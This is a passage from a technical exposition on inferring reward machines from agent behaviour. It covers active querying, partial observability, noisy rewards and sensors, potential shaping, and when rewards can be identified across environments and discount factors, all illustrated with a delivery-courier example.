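The active method saves less time than memory because it still has to solve the depth-6 problem first, which took 2,350 of its 3,545 seconds. In the warehouse, it started at depth 3 with more than 150,000 solutions, of which Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials reached the true solutions by depth 12, while random queries had produced no useful constraint by depth 20.

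Shehab and colleagues motivate the method with a claim that is too strong. They state that once the observer has covered depth l, a longer history can't rule out any candidate if the true machine is at the same node after the whole history as after its first l states. The delivery task is a counterexample. The true machine is in u2 after both p d p and p d p d, yet p d p d rules out a skeleton that survives depth three. That skeleton returns to u0 when the courier goes to the depot after a delivery, and sends p d p d and d to the same node, although the courier acts differently after them. The algorithm doesn't depend on the claim, because it ranks pairs by how much the candidates disagree.

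With a real agent, the observer would have to estimate the probabilities in step 4 by producing each chosen history many times. The method can query up to 1,750 pairs from depth 6 to depth 13. At 4,100 visits to each history, as in the delivery task at λ = 1, this would require about 14 million visits.

### Remembering the task or remembering the world

Shehab and colleagues note that an agent may need memory either because the task has stages or because the agent doesn't see the full state and has to remember what it saw earlier. Their method assumes the first reason, so it would attribute any dependence on history to the reward machine.

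In the cookie building of Toro Icarte and colleagues, pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the blue or the green room. A reward machine with one node gives the right rewards. But the agent can't see into other rooms. An agent in the hallway that has just found the blue room empty will head for the green room, whereas one that has just pressed the button may try the blue room first. An observer who assumed that the agent could see everything would treat these histories as a negative pair and add an unnecessary node to the reward machine.

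The observer would make the same mistake even if they could see the cookie. The cookie may be in the green room in both cases, with the agent at the same spot in the hallway. The full state is then identical, and the agent acts differently because what it knows is different. Glass walls would help separate the two explanations. The agent would no longer have to remember where the cookie is, but a courier whose contract requires a pickup would still have to remember whether she had made one.

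Toro Icarte and colleagues look for machines that store what the agent needs to know about the world. They call a machine perfect if its node, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. They prove that a perfect machine exists if the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs (probability distributions over the hidden state), and that the best policy based on the current observation and a perfect machine's node is optimal for the original problem.

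To find such a machine from traces, they score each candidate by how well it narrows down the next event. Let N(u, e) be the set of events that have followed event e at node u. Each step of a trace that passes through u and e adds log |N(u, e)| to the score, and they choose the candidate with the lowest total. In the cookie building, if we count repeated events as one, five events can follow the hallway in a machine with one node: the orange room, the blue room with or without a cookie, and the green room with or without a cookie. Each such step therefore adds log 5, about 1.61. At a node that records a cookie in the green room, only three events can follow the hallway, so the step adds log 3, about 1.10.

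This score leaves out the rewards, which Toro Icarte and colleagues fill in afterwards by averaging. It also depends only on which events are possible, not how likely they are. If some earlier event raised the chance of a cookie in the green room from 10 to 90 per cent, both outcomes would remain possible, so remembering that event would not improve the score. Perfect machines reach the lowest score as the data grow, but imperfect ones may reach it too.

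The number of nodes needed to model the cookie building therefore depends on what the observer wants to explain. One node is enough to explain the rewards, and three are enough for an optimal policy that presses the button, tries the blue room and then goes to the green room if necessary. Predicting what the agent will see takes four nodes.

### Rewards that vary by chance

Suppose customers tip, so that the reward for a delivery varies from 0.9 to 1.1. If p d yields 0.94 in one episode and 1.07 in another, no ordinary reward machine fits both, because it must give the same reward for the same event sequence. If p d yields 0.94 and d p d yields 1.07, an ordinary machine does fit, but it needs an extra node to record the early d. The machine keeps growing as more amounts appear.

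An unexpected reward can therefore mean that chance changed the amount or that the machine was at a different node. Finite data may not distinguish these explanations, because a large enough machine without noise can fit any finite set of traces in which the same event sequence always earns the same reward.

Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, address this by giving each move a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed reward. The next node still depends only on the current node and the event. They call two machines equivalent in expectation if their mean rewards agree at every step of every event sequence, and they show that such machines have the same optimal policy. For example, a contract that pays 1 for each delivery is equivalent in expectation to one that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability.

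Their learner needs a bound ε on how far a reward can stray from the middle of its range. For simplicity, they first assume symmetric noise, which makes the middle the mean. A machine fits a trace if every reward lies within ε of the mean for that move. When a trace doesn't fit, the learner first tries to repair its current machine by shifting the means. If that fails, it searches for a smallest machine that fits all the stored counterexamples, as joint inference does for exact rewards. It then re-estimates each mean from the observed rewards.

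The re-estimation matters because the bound, ε, is the same for every move. In one of the paper's examples, one event gives a reward between 0 and 1 and another gives a reward between 10 and 100, so ε is 45. Any mean between −44 and 45 for the first event then fits all the data, however much data there is.

The learner also needs a guarantee that noise never completely hides a difference between moves. Corazza and colleagues assume that if the reward ranges of two moves both fit inside one interval of width 2ε, the moves have the same mean. Rewards spread evenly over 0.1 to 0.2 and over 0 to 1 violate this assumption, since both ranges fit inside 0 to 1 but their means are 0.15 and 0.5. A learner that used only the bound could treat the two moves as one.

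When the assumption holds, the bound can greatly reduce the data needed. Suppose picking up twice before a delivery raises the average pay from 1.00 to 1.01, and tips still vary evenly by up to 0.1 either way. Comparing averages would take about 720 deliveries of each kind to keep both error rates at 5 per cent. A learner given the bound can separate the two cases once two payments differ by more than 0.2, which has a 95 per cent chance of happening within about 95 deliveries of each kind. Without a reliable bound, a gap that wide could be due to a larger tip.

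Corazza and colleagues prove that, if the agent keeps exploring, their learner converges in the limit to a machine that is equivalent in expectation to the true one. The learner recovers the average rewards but not their full distributions. Their definition of equivalence covers every event sequence, but the result can only hold for attainable ones. In the corridor where the courier always passes the depot, a one-node machine still fits every trace after tips are added.

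They compared the learner with joint inference and with a baseline that repeats each surprising episode and averages the rewards. In the first task, an agent has to fetch equipment, mine gold or platinum and take it to a market with fluctuating prices. The learner reached the optimal policy faster than the baseline, which repeated each episode 20 times. Joint inference inferred larger and larger machines until it ran out of time. In the second task, a farming cycle, the baseline had to repeat each episode only five times but got stuck because the same episode rarely occurred twice. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

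### Sensors that misread events

A reward can also be surprising because the observer recorded the wrong events. A sensor that misses the second pickup in p p d does no harm, but if it misses the only pickup before a delivery, the delivery seems to earn a reward without a parcel.

When an event is rare, even a very accurate sensor's detections can often be wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office with 108 cells, two of which have coffee machines. The coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. In 10,800 visits spread evenly over the cells, it would correctly detect coffee 198 times and falsely detect it 106 times, so only 65 per cent of its detections would be right.

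Misread events weaken traces that would otherwise be decisive. With exact events, an unrewarded second delivery in p d p d rules out the machine that rewards every round. Suppose instead that each pickup detection is right with probability 0.8. Under the every-round machine, the reward is then missing only if the second pickup never happened, which has probability 0.2. Under the true machine, there is no reward either way, so the trace favours the true machine by a factor of five. Two such traces favour it by a factor of 25 if the sensor's errors are independent, but the second trace adds nothing if the sensor makes the same mistake each time.

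Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, draws ten event sequences from each noisy trace according to the events' probabilities. It then searches for a machine, balancing the machine's simplicity against the number of sequences left unexplained. Such a learner can mistake rare but genuine sequences for sensor errors, so the method also generates examples from its previous machine to avoid forgetting them. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each node of the machine. It learns a new machine when these probabilities too poorly match the outcomes of recent episodes.

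For this comparison, the agent has to know for certain whether an episode has ended in success, ended in failure or not ended. Corazza and colleagues assume the opposite, that events are exact and rewards are noisy. If both were noisy, an unexpected reward could come from chance, a different node or a misread event.

In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested the first version of the method on three office tasks. With one noisy sensor, its agents often did as well as agents with the correct machine. In the coffee task, when all three relevant sensors were noisy and a detection was right only half the time, learning did not finish within 24 hours. They found that detections had to be right roughly 75 per cent of the time for learning to be practical.

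They also tried a simpler approach, treating an event as real whenever its probability exceeded a threshold. When each detection was right with probability 0.8, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but with a threshold of 0.9 the agent learned nothing because no detection exceeded it.

The 2026 version uses neural networks for the policy and also handles a continuous environment. Parac and colleagues tested it with detections that were right 100, 90 and 80 per cent of the time. In an office with two coffee machines, 80 per cent corresponds to a sensor that is right in about 99.5 per cent of steps. With noise on only the first event or events that each task needs, the results in the office were:

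| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that assumes exact events | Recurrent network without a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | matches the correct machine at all levels | works without noise, much worse with it | never succeeds consistently |
| Coffee and mail, then office | comparable to the correct machine at all levels | works without noise, even worse with it | fails |
| Visit A, B, C and D in order | succeeds at 100 and 90 per cent, worse at 80 | works without noise, fails to converge with it | fails |

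The drop at 80 per cent in the last task came from one particularly difficult set of maps, but longer tasks are also harder in general. When Parac and colleagues varied the number of places to visit at this noise level, performance was high for up to three places, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. If the sensors detect every required event, a sampled sequence has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of retaining all of them for three places and a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵) for five. False detections further reduce the share of error-free sequences.

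When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct one. In the correct machine, every step adds a little false probability that the agent has already fetched the coffee and reached the office. Once the total reaches one half, the episode ends, even if the agent has done neither. This probability builds up more slowly in the learned machine, so its agents earn more reward. An observer who chose between the two machines by the agents' scores would therefore pick the wrong one.

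## The same policy from machines with different rewards and different memory

Machines with different rewards and different numbers of nodes can induce the same policy. This creates another ambiguity, which remains even when an observer has enough data to average out noise, reads every event correctly, and knows the agent's policy exactly.

### What a policy leaves open

The problem already exists for ordinary rewards, which depend only on the environment's state and the agent's action. Adding a constant to every reward changes no decision, as with the delivery machine. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't affect an agent that maximizes only reward, but it changes the behavior of an agent with an entropy term, because the softmax rule depends on the rewards divided by λ. A courier who earns 10 per delivery at λ = 1 behaves like one who earns 1 at λ = 0.1. With an entropy term, then, the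 scale of the rewards is ambiguous only if the observer doesn't know λ.

Potential shaping gives each state s a potential Φ(s), which can be any number, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 and proved that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

For any choice of state values V, the reward λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′) | s, a] explains an entropy-regularised policy π, where s′ is the next state. Cao and colleagues prove that no other rewards explain π in the given environment.

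With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The n missing numbers are the values V(s), which the policy doesn't determine. The observer therefore can't separate an action's immediate reward from the later rewards it makes possible.

The amount of ambiguity depends on the data, and whether it matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) groups together reward functions that produce the same data. A data source is good enough for a purpose if all the rewards in each group serve that purpose equally well. When the data source is an entropy-regularised policy, two rewards are in the same group exactly when potential shaping and redistribution can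 turn one into the other. Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. If the data are trajectories sampled from the policy, the rewards on transitions the agent can never reach can also take any value.

### A potential for each node

In a reward machine, the nodes can have potentials too. Give each node u a number Φ(u) and change the rewards to

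ρ′(u, e) = ρ(u, e) + γΦ(δ(u, e)) − Φ(u).

Let x₀, x₁, x₂, … be the nodes that the machine visits, with x₀ = u_I. Over the first k events, the change in total discounted reward is

Σ_{t<k} γᵗ [γΦ(xₜ₊₁) − Φ(xₜ)] = γᵏΦ(xₖ) − Φ(u_I).

All the other terms cancel, because each potential appears once with a plus sign and once, at the next step, with a minus sign. There are finitely many nodes, so the potentials are bounded and γᵏΦ(xₖ) shrinks to 0 as k grows. The discounted return of every infinite trace therefore falls by exactly Φ(u_I). The entropy term doesn't involve the rewards, so the objective changes by the same constant for every policy and the optimal policy stays the same.

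For example, take a machine with two nodes that never gives a reward, let p switch between the nodes and let d leave the node unchanged. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of 0 and 10, the rewards become:

| Node | Potential | On reading p | On reading d |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0 | go to B, pay 9 | stay in A, pay 0 |
| B | 10 | go to A, pay −10 | stay in B, pay −1 |

The courier receives a reward of 9 on entering B, −1 for each d she produces there, and −10 when she leaves. If she leaves at the next event, her discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If she stays forever, it is 9 − (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9 − 9 = 0. Every infinite trace from A has a discounted total of 0, so she chooses evenly between her moves, exactly as she would under a machine whose rewards are all 0.

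An observer who sees each reward notices the difference as soon as the first p gives a reward of 9, but one who sees only the total for each infinite run never does. Skalse and colleagues prove in general that such totals do not reveal any shaping whose potential is 0 at the start.

Comparisons between short stretches of behaviour can be much more informative. Suppose a person chooses between doing nothing and taking a single step with reward r, and prefers the step with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βr)), where β measures how reliably they choose. At β = 1, they prefer a d in node B, which has reward −1, 27 per cent of the time. If its reward were 0, they would prefer it 50 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer who knows β can recover every attainable reward from such frequencies. A person who never made mistakes would give less information, because their answers would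 show only which option was better, not by how much.

### More nodes than the policy needs

The two-node example extends to a ring of any n nodes, numbered from 0 to n − 1, where p moves to the next node and d leaves the node unchanged. If node i has potential 10i and γ = 0.9, d gives a reward of −i at node i. A single d therefore distinguishes any two nodes, and no machine with fewer than n nodes can produce these rewards. But the discounted rewards on every infinite trace from node 0 still total 0, and the courier still acts as if every reward were 0.

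If the ring has a thousand nodes, an observer of the rewards has to find all thousand, while an observer of the behaviour needs only one. Shehab and colleagues use the behavioural standard, calling a machine minimal if no policy-equivalent machine has fewer nodes. The number of nodes a policy requires is thus a lower bound on the size of the true machine, which can be arbitrarily larger.

Shaping can also make different nodes alike. In the block-stacking task, a potential of 10 on the success node allows success and failure to share a node.

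The delivery task shows how far the rewards can change without affecting the policy. In the two-place environment the courier chooses the next event directly, so we can apply the theorem of Cao and colleagues with nodes as states and events as actions. The machine has six rewards and the policy supplies three numbers, one per node, which leaves three free numbers. These are exactly the potentials of the three nodes. If we choose them so that every node has value 0, each reward becomes λ log π(e | u), where π(e | u) is the probability that she chooses event e at node u. For γ = 0.9 and λ = 1:

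| Node | Original reward for p | Original reward for d | New reward for p | New reward for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | 0 | 0 | −0.62 | −0.77 |
| u1 | 0 | 1 | −0.78 | −0.61 |
| u2 | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The new machine gives almost the same reward for a successful delivery (−0.61) as for a first pickup (−0.62), yet the courier behaves identically under both machines. Under the original contract, she fetches a parcel because she will earn something for it later, whereas under the new one she slightly prefers that step for its own sake. Her behaviour at a single discount factor can't show which explanation is true. Cao and colleagues point out that many maximum-entropy methods for inferring rewards tacitly assume the second, in which the agent doesn't look ahead.

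These potentials also remove the surplus nodes. The shaped rewards depend only on the policy, so all machines that share the policy here become input-output equivalent, except for the reward on the first event, which comes before the courier's first choice. In the ring, for instance, every reward becomes log ½ and all the nodes can merge.

### What changes when episodes end

If an episode stops after k events, the term γᵏΦ(xₖ) doesn't vanish. In the two-node example, an episode that ends in A totals 0 and one that ends in B totals 10 × 0.9ᵏ. A courier whose episode ends after one event earns 9 for producing p and nothing for producing d, so she now has a reason to prefer p.

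Shaping is certain to be harmless in finite episodes if the potential is 0 at every node where an episode can end. Skalse and colleagues' definition requires terminal states to have a potential of 0. If all episodes have the same length, the potential only needs to be equal at all the possible final nodes. One way to meet the first condition is to add an event that marks the end of the episode and leads to a node with potential 0. In the two-node example, that event has to subtract 10 from the courier's reward if she is in B.

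Even adding a constant to every reward can violate the condition. At γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every reward is the same as giving every node a potential of −50. This is harmless in a task that never ends or has a fixed length. But if the episode ends at the first successful delivery, the courier can keep collecting 5 per event by not delivering.

An ending can also help the observer, because it exposes potentials. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study entropy-regularised agents that act for a fixed number of steps. They show that if the environment is deterministic and has a single starting state, the policy determines the total reward of every trajectory up to a shared constant. Recovering the reward of each step then requires sufficiently varied trajectories. When the agent can get from any state and action to any other, long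 enough episodes provide this variety exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state where the agent can stay still is enough to make the environment aperiodic, so Kim and colleagues suggest that a scientist studying mice in a maze use a design that lets the mouse stay where it is.

The delivery machine never leaves u2, so that exact condition doesn't cover it, but we can work out its rewards directly if we know its nodes and moves. Suppose every episode has three events and the courier knows this. The environment chooses the first event and the courier chooses the other two.

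- With one choice left, only the next reward matters, so her probabilities at each node reveal the difference between the rewards for p and d there.
- With two choices left, she also takes into account what the final choice will be worth at the next node. Her behaviour at u0 therefore compares u1 with u0, and her behaviour at u1 compares u1 with u2.

Together, these choices determine all six rewards up to one shared constant. In the endless task, three numbers remained undetermined no matter how long the observer watched. The observer must, however, compare histories of the same length, because the courier's behaviour at a given node now depends on how many choices are left.

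The method can fail in random environments. Kim and colleagues give the example of an environment in which every action leads to a uniformly random state. Even if one state gives more reward than the others, the agent can't make itself more likely to reach it, so it behaves as it would if all states gave equal reward. Cao and colleagues extend the positive result to random environments in which the agent's actions have sufficiently varied effects, provided the observer knows the reward at the end.

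### Rewards tied to nodes and events

When events don't correspond directly to actions, potentials could in principle depend on the agent's place as well as the machine's node. If the reward could depend freely on place, node and action, each attainable combination of place and node would have one free potential. In the four-room patrol task, with 16 cells and four nodes, that is up to 64 potentials. But a four-node machine that reads four events has only 16 rewards. Four of those 16 degrees of freedom are node potentials, which no policy can determine in a task without an end.

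A reward machine rules out most potentials that depend on the place. Suppose the environment is deterministic, two places can both occur with the machine at node u, and the agent can go from either to the same third place. The machine reads the same event in both cases, so it gives the same reward and moves to the same node. The two places must then have the same potential at u. If such links connect all the places that can occur with each node, only the node potentials remain. Cao and colleagues prove a similar condition for rewards that depend only on the state. In a deterministic environment, the policy determines such a reward up to a constant exactly when shared predecessors link all the states.

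Without these links, a machine's rewards can change in more ways without changing the policy. Suppose a courier serves several stops on each side of a river and has to cross at every step. With γ = 0.9, we can add 9 to the reward for every event on the east bank and subtract 10 for every event on the west bank. Her policy stays the same because she alternates between the banks whatever she does. A one-node machine can output these rewards because each event determines which bank she is on.

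When chance alone decides which event the machine reads, reward can be moved between events without changing the policy, as long as the expected reward stays the same. Suppose the customer is at home for half of all deliveries, the machine reads a different event in each case, and either event completes the task. A contract that pays 1 in both cases induces the same policy as one that pays 2 if the customer is in and 0 if not. The observer could tell these contracts apart if the courier could choose between two doors with different chances of finding someone in, because she would prefer the door with the better chance only under the second contract.

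### Using the machine somewhere else

The derivation for node potentials doesn't mention the transition probabilities. A machine that differs from the true one only by node shaping therefore induces the right policy in every endless environment with the same discount factor. Other differences are harmless only as long as the environment stays the same:

| How the learned machine differs from the true one | New environment, same discount factor | Same environment, new discount factor |
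|---|---|---|
| Node potentials | same policy | policy can differ |
| Bonus and charge for the two river banks | policy can differ | same policy |
| Reward moved between chance events | policy can differ | same policy |
| Rewards on unattainable traces | policy can differ | same policy |

If the river courier no longer has to cross, the machine with the bonus gives her 9 extra reward for every step she stays on the east bank. If the customer is in 80 per cent of the time instead of 50, the contract that pays 2 or 0 is worth an average of 1.6 per delivery, while the other is still worth 1. If there is a new door, the one-node machine from the corridor example sends the courier through it without a parcel.

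Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, a reward that fits all the behaviour in the first can assign any expected reward to an action in the second. Their proof relies on a reward that can vary freely with the state, the action and the next state. A reward machine has less freedom, because it must give the same reward wherever the same node and event recur. But it may also have merged histories that can be told apart only in the new environment, a problem that does not arise in their setting.

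The observer's ability to predict the courier's behaviour elsewhere therefore depends on the first environment. In the two-place delivery environment, the courier can produce either event at any time, so node shaping is the only ambiguity left in a machine that fits her whole policy. Such a machine predicts her behaviour in any other endless environment with only these two events, as long as γ and λ stay the same, even if the observer never learns what she is paid for a delivery. A machine fitted in a corridor may not predict her behaviour in other environments, even if the observer sees every reward.

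### Several environments and several discount factors

A second environment can expose some of these differences. Cao and colleagues' result that two discount factors can determine a reward up to a constant also holds for two environments that differ enough. Their criterion is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with an equivalent test, which uses a matrix built from the two discount factors and the transition probabilities for each action. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. The test also extends to more than two agents.

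Applied to a reward machine, this seems to contradict the claim that node shaping preserves the policy in every environment. If that claim holds, no set of environments can distinguish a shaped machine from the original.

The theorem assumes that both agents get the same reward for each state and action. A reward machine instead bases the reward on the next event, so its expected reward for an action depends on the transition probabilities. For example, suppose an action taken in node A produces p with probability 0.5 in one building and 0.8 in another. The two-node machine from the loan example then gives that action an expected reward of 4.5 in the first building and 7.2 in the second. Additional environments can rule out the other differences in the table, but with a single discount factor they can never rule out the node potentials.

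A second discount factor can remove them. If a machine is shaped for discount factor γ and the agent actually uses γ′, the potentials change its total by

−Φ(u_I) + (γ − γ′) Σₜ γ′ᵗ Φ(xₜ₊₁).

The sum now depends on which nodes the agent visits. In the loan example, before discounting, each visit to B adds 4 to the sum for a courier with γ′ = 0.5 and subtracts 0.9 for a courier with γ′ = 0.99, so the impatient courier seeks the loan and the patient one avoids it.

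For the delivery machine, two discount factors are enough to determine all six rewards up to a constant. Suppose the observer knows the nodes and moves, watches the courier in the two-place environment, and finds that a second set of rewards also fits at both γ₁ and γ₂. It must differ from the true rewards by potentials Φ₁ for the first discount factor and Φ₂ for the second. The change in rewards is the same in both cases, so for every node u and each node w that can follow it,

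Φ₁(u) − Φ₂(u) = γ₁Φ₁(w) − γ₂Φ₂(w).

The right-hand side must therefore be equal for all the nodes that can follow u. Both u0 and u1 can follow u0, and both u1 and u2 can follow u1, so the right-hand side has the same value c at all three nodes. Then Φ₁ − Φ₂ also equals c at every node, and solving the two equations gives Φ₁ = c(1 − γ₂)/(γ₁ − γ₂). Φ₁ is therefore the same at every node, so the two sets of rewards differ only by a constant.

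The effect is large enough to observe. At γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a courier with a parcel heads for the door 65 per cent of the time under the original contract. Under the contract with every node's value set to 0, she still does so 54 per cent of the time, as she did at γ = 0.9. Two discount factors close together would be much less informative, because γ − γ′ multiplies the effect of the potentials.

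An observer can rarely choose an agent's discount factor, but can sometimes change its effective value by changing how long the agent expects an episode to last. If the agent knows that each episode stops with probability 4/9 after every step, rewards and entropy one step ahead count only 5/9 as much as before. A courier with γ = 0.9 then acts as if her discount factor were 0.5.

Some parts of a machine can't be recovered from behaviour even with this method. Suppose the delivery contract also pays a bonus of 5 on every seventh event, whatever the event is. A machine needs 21 nodes to produce these rewards, because it must combine the three stages of the task with a count from one to seven. The courier can't affect the count, so three nodes still describe her behaviour in every endless environment and at every discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that if part of the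 state evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state, observing any number of agents isn't enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. They therefore also study the easier goal of predicting behaviour in a new environment, which doesn't always require the exact reward.

The bonus would affect the courier's behaviour if she could decide when to stop working. After six events she would have a reason to stay for one more, and an observer could then begin to recover the count.
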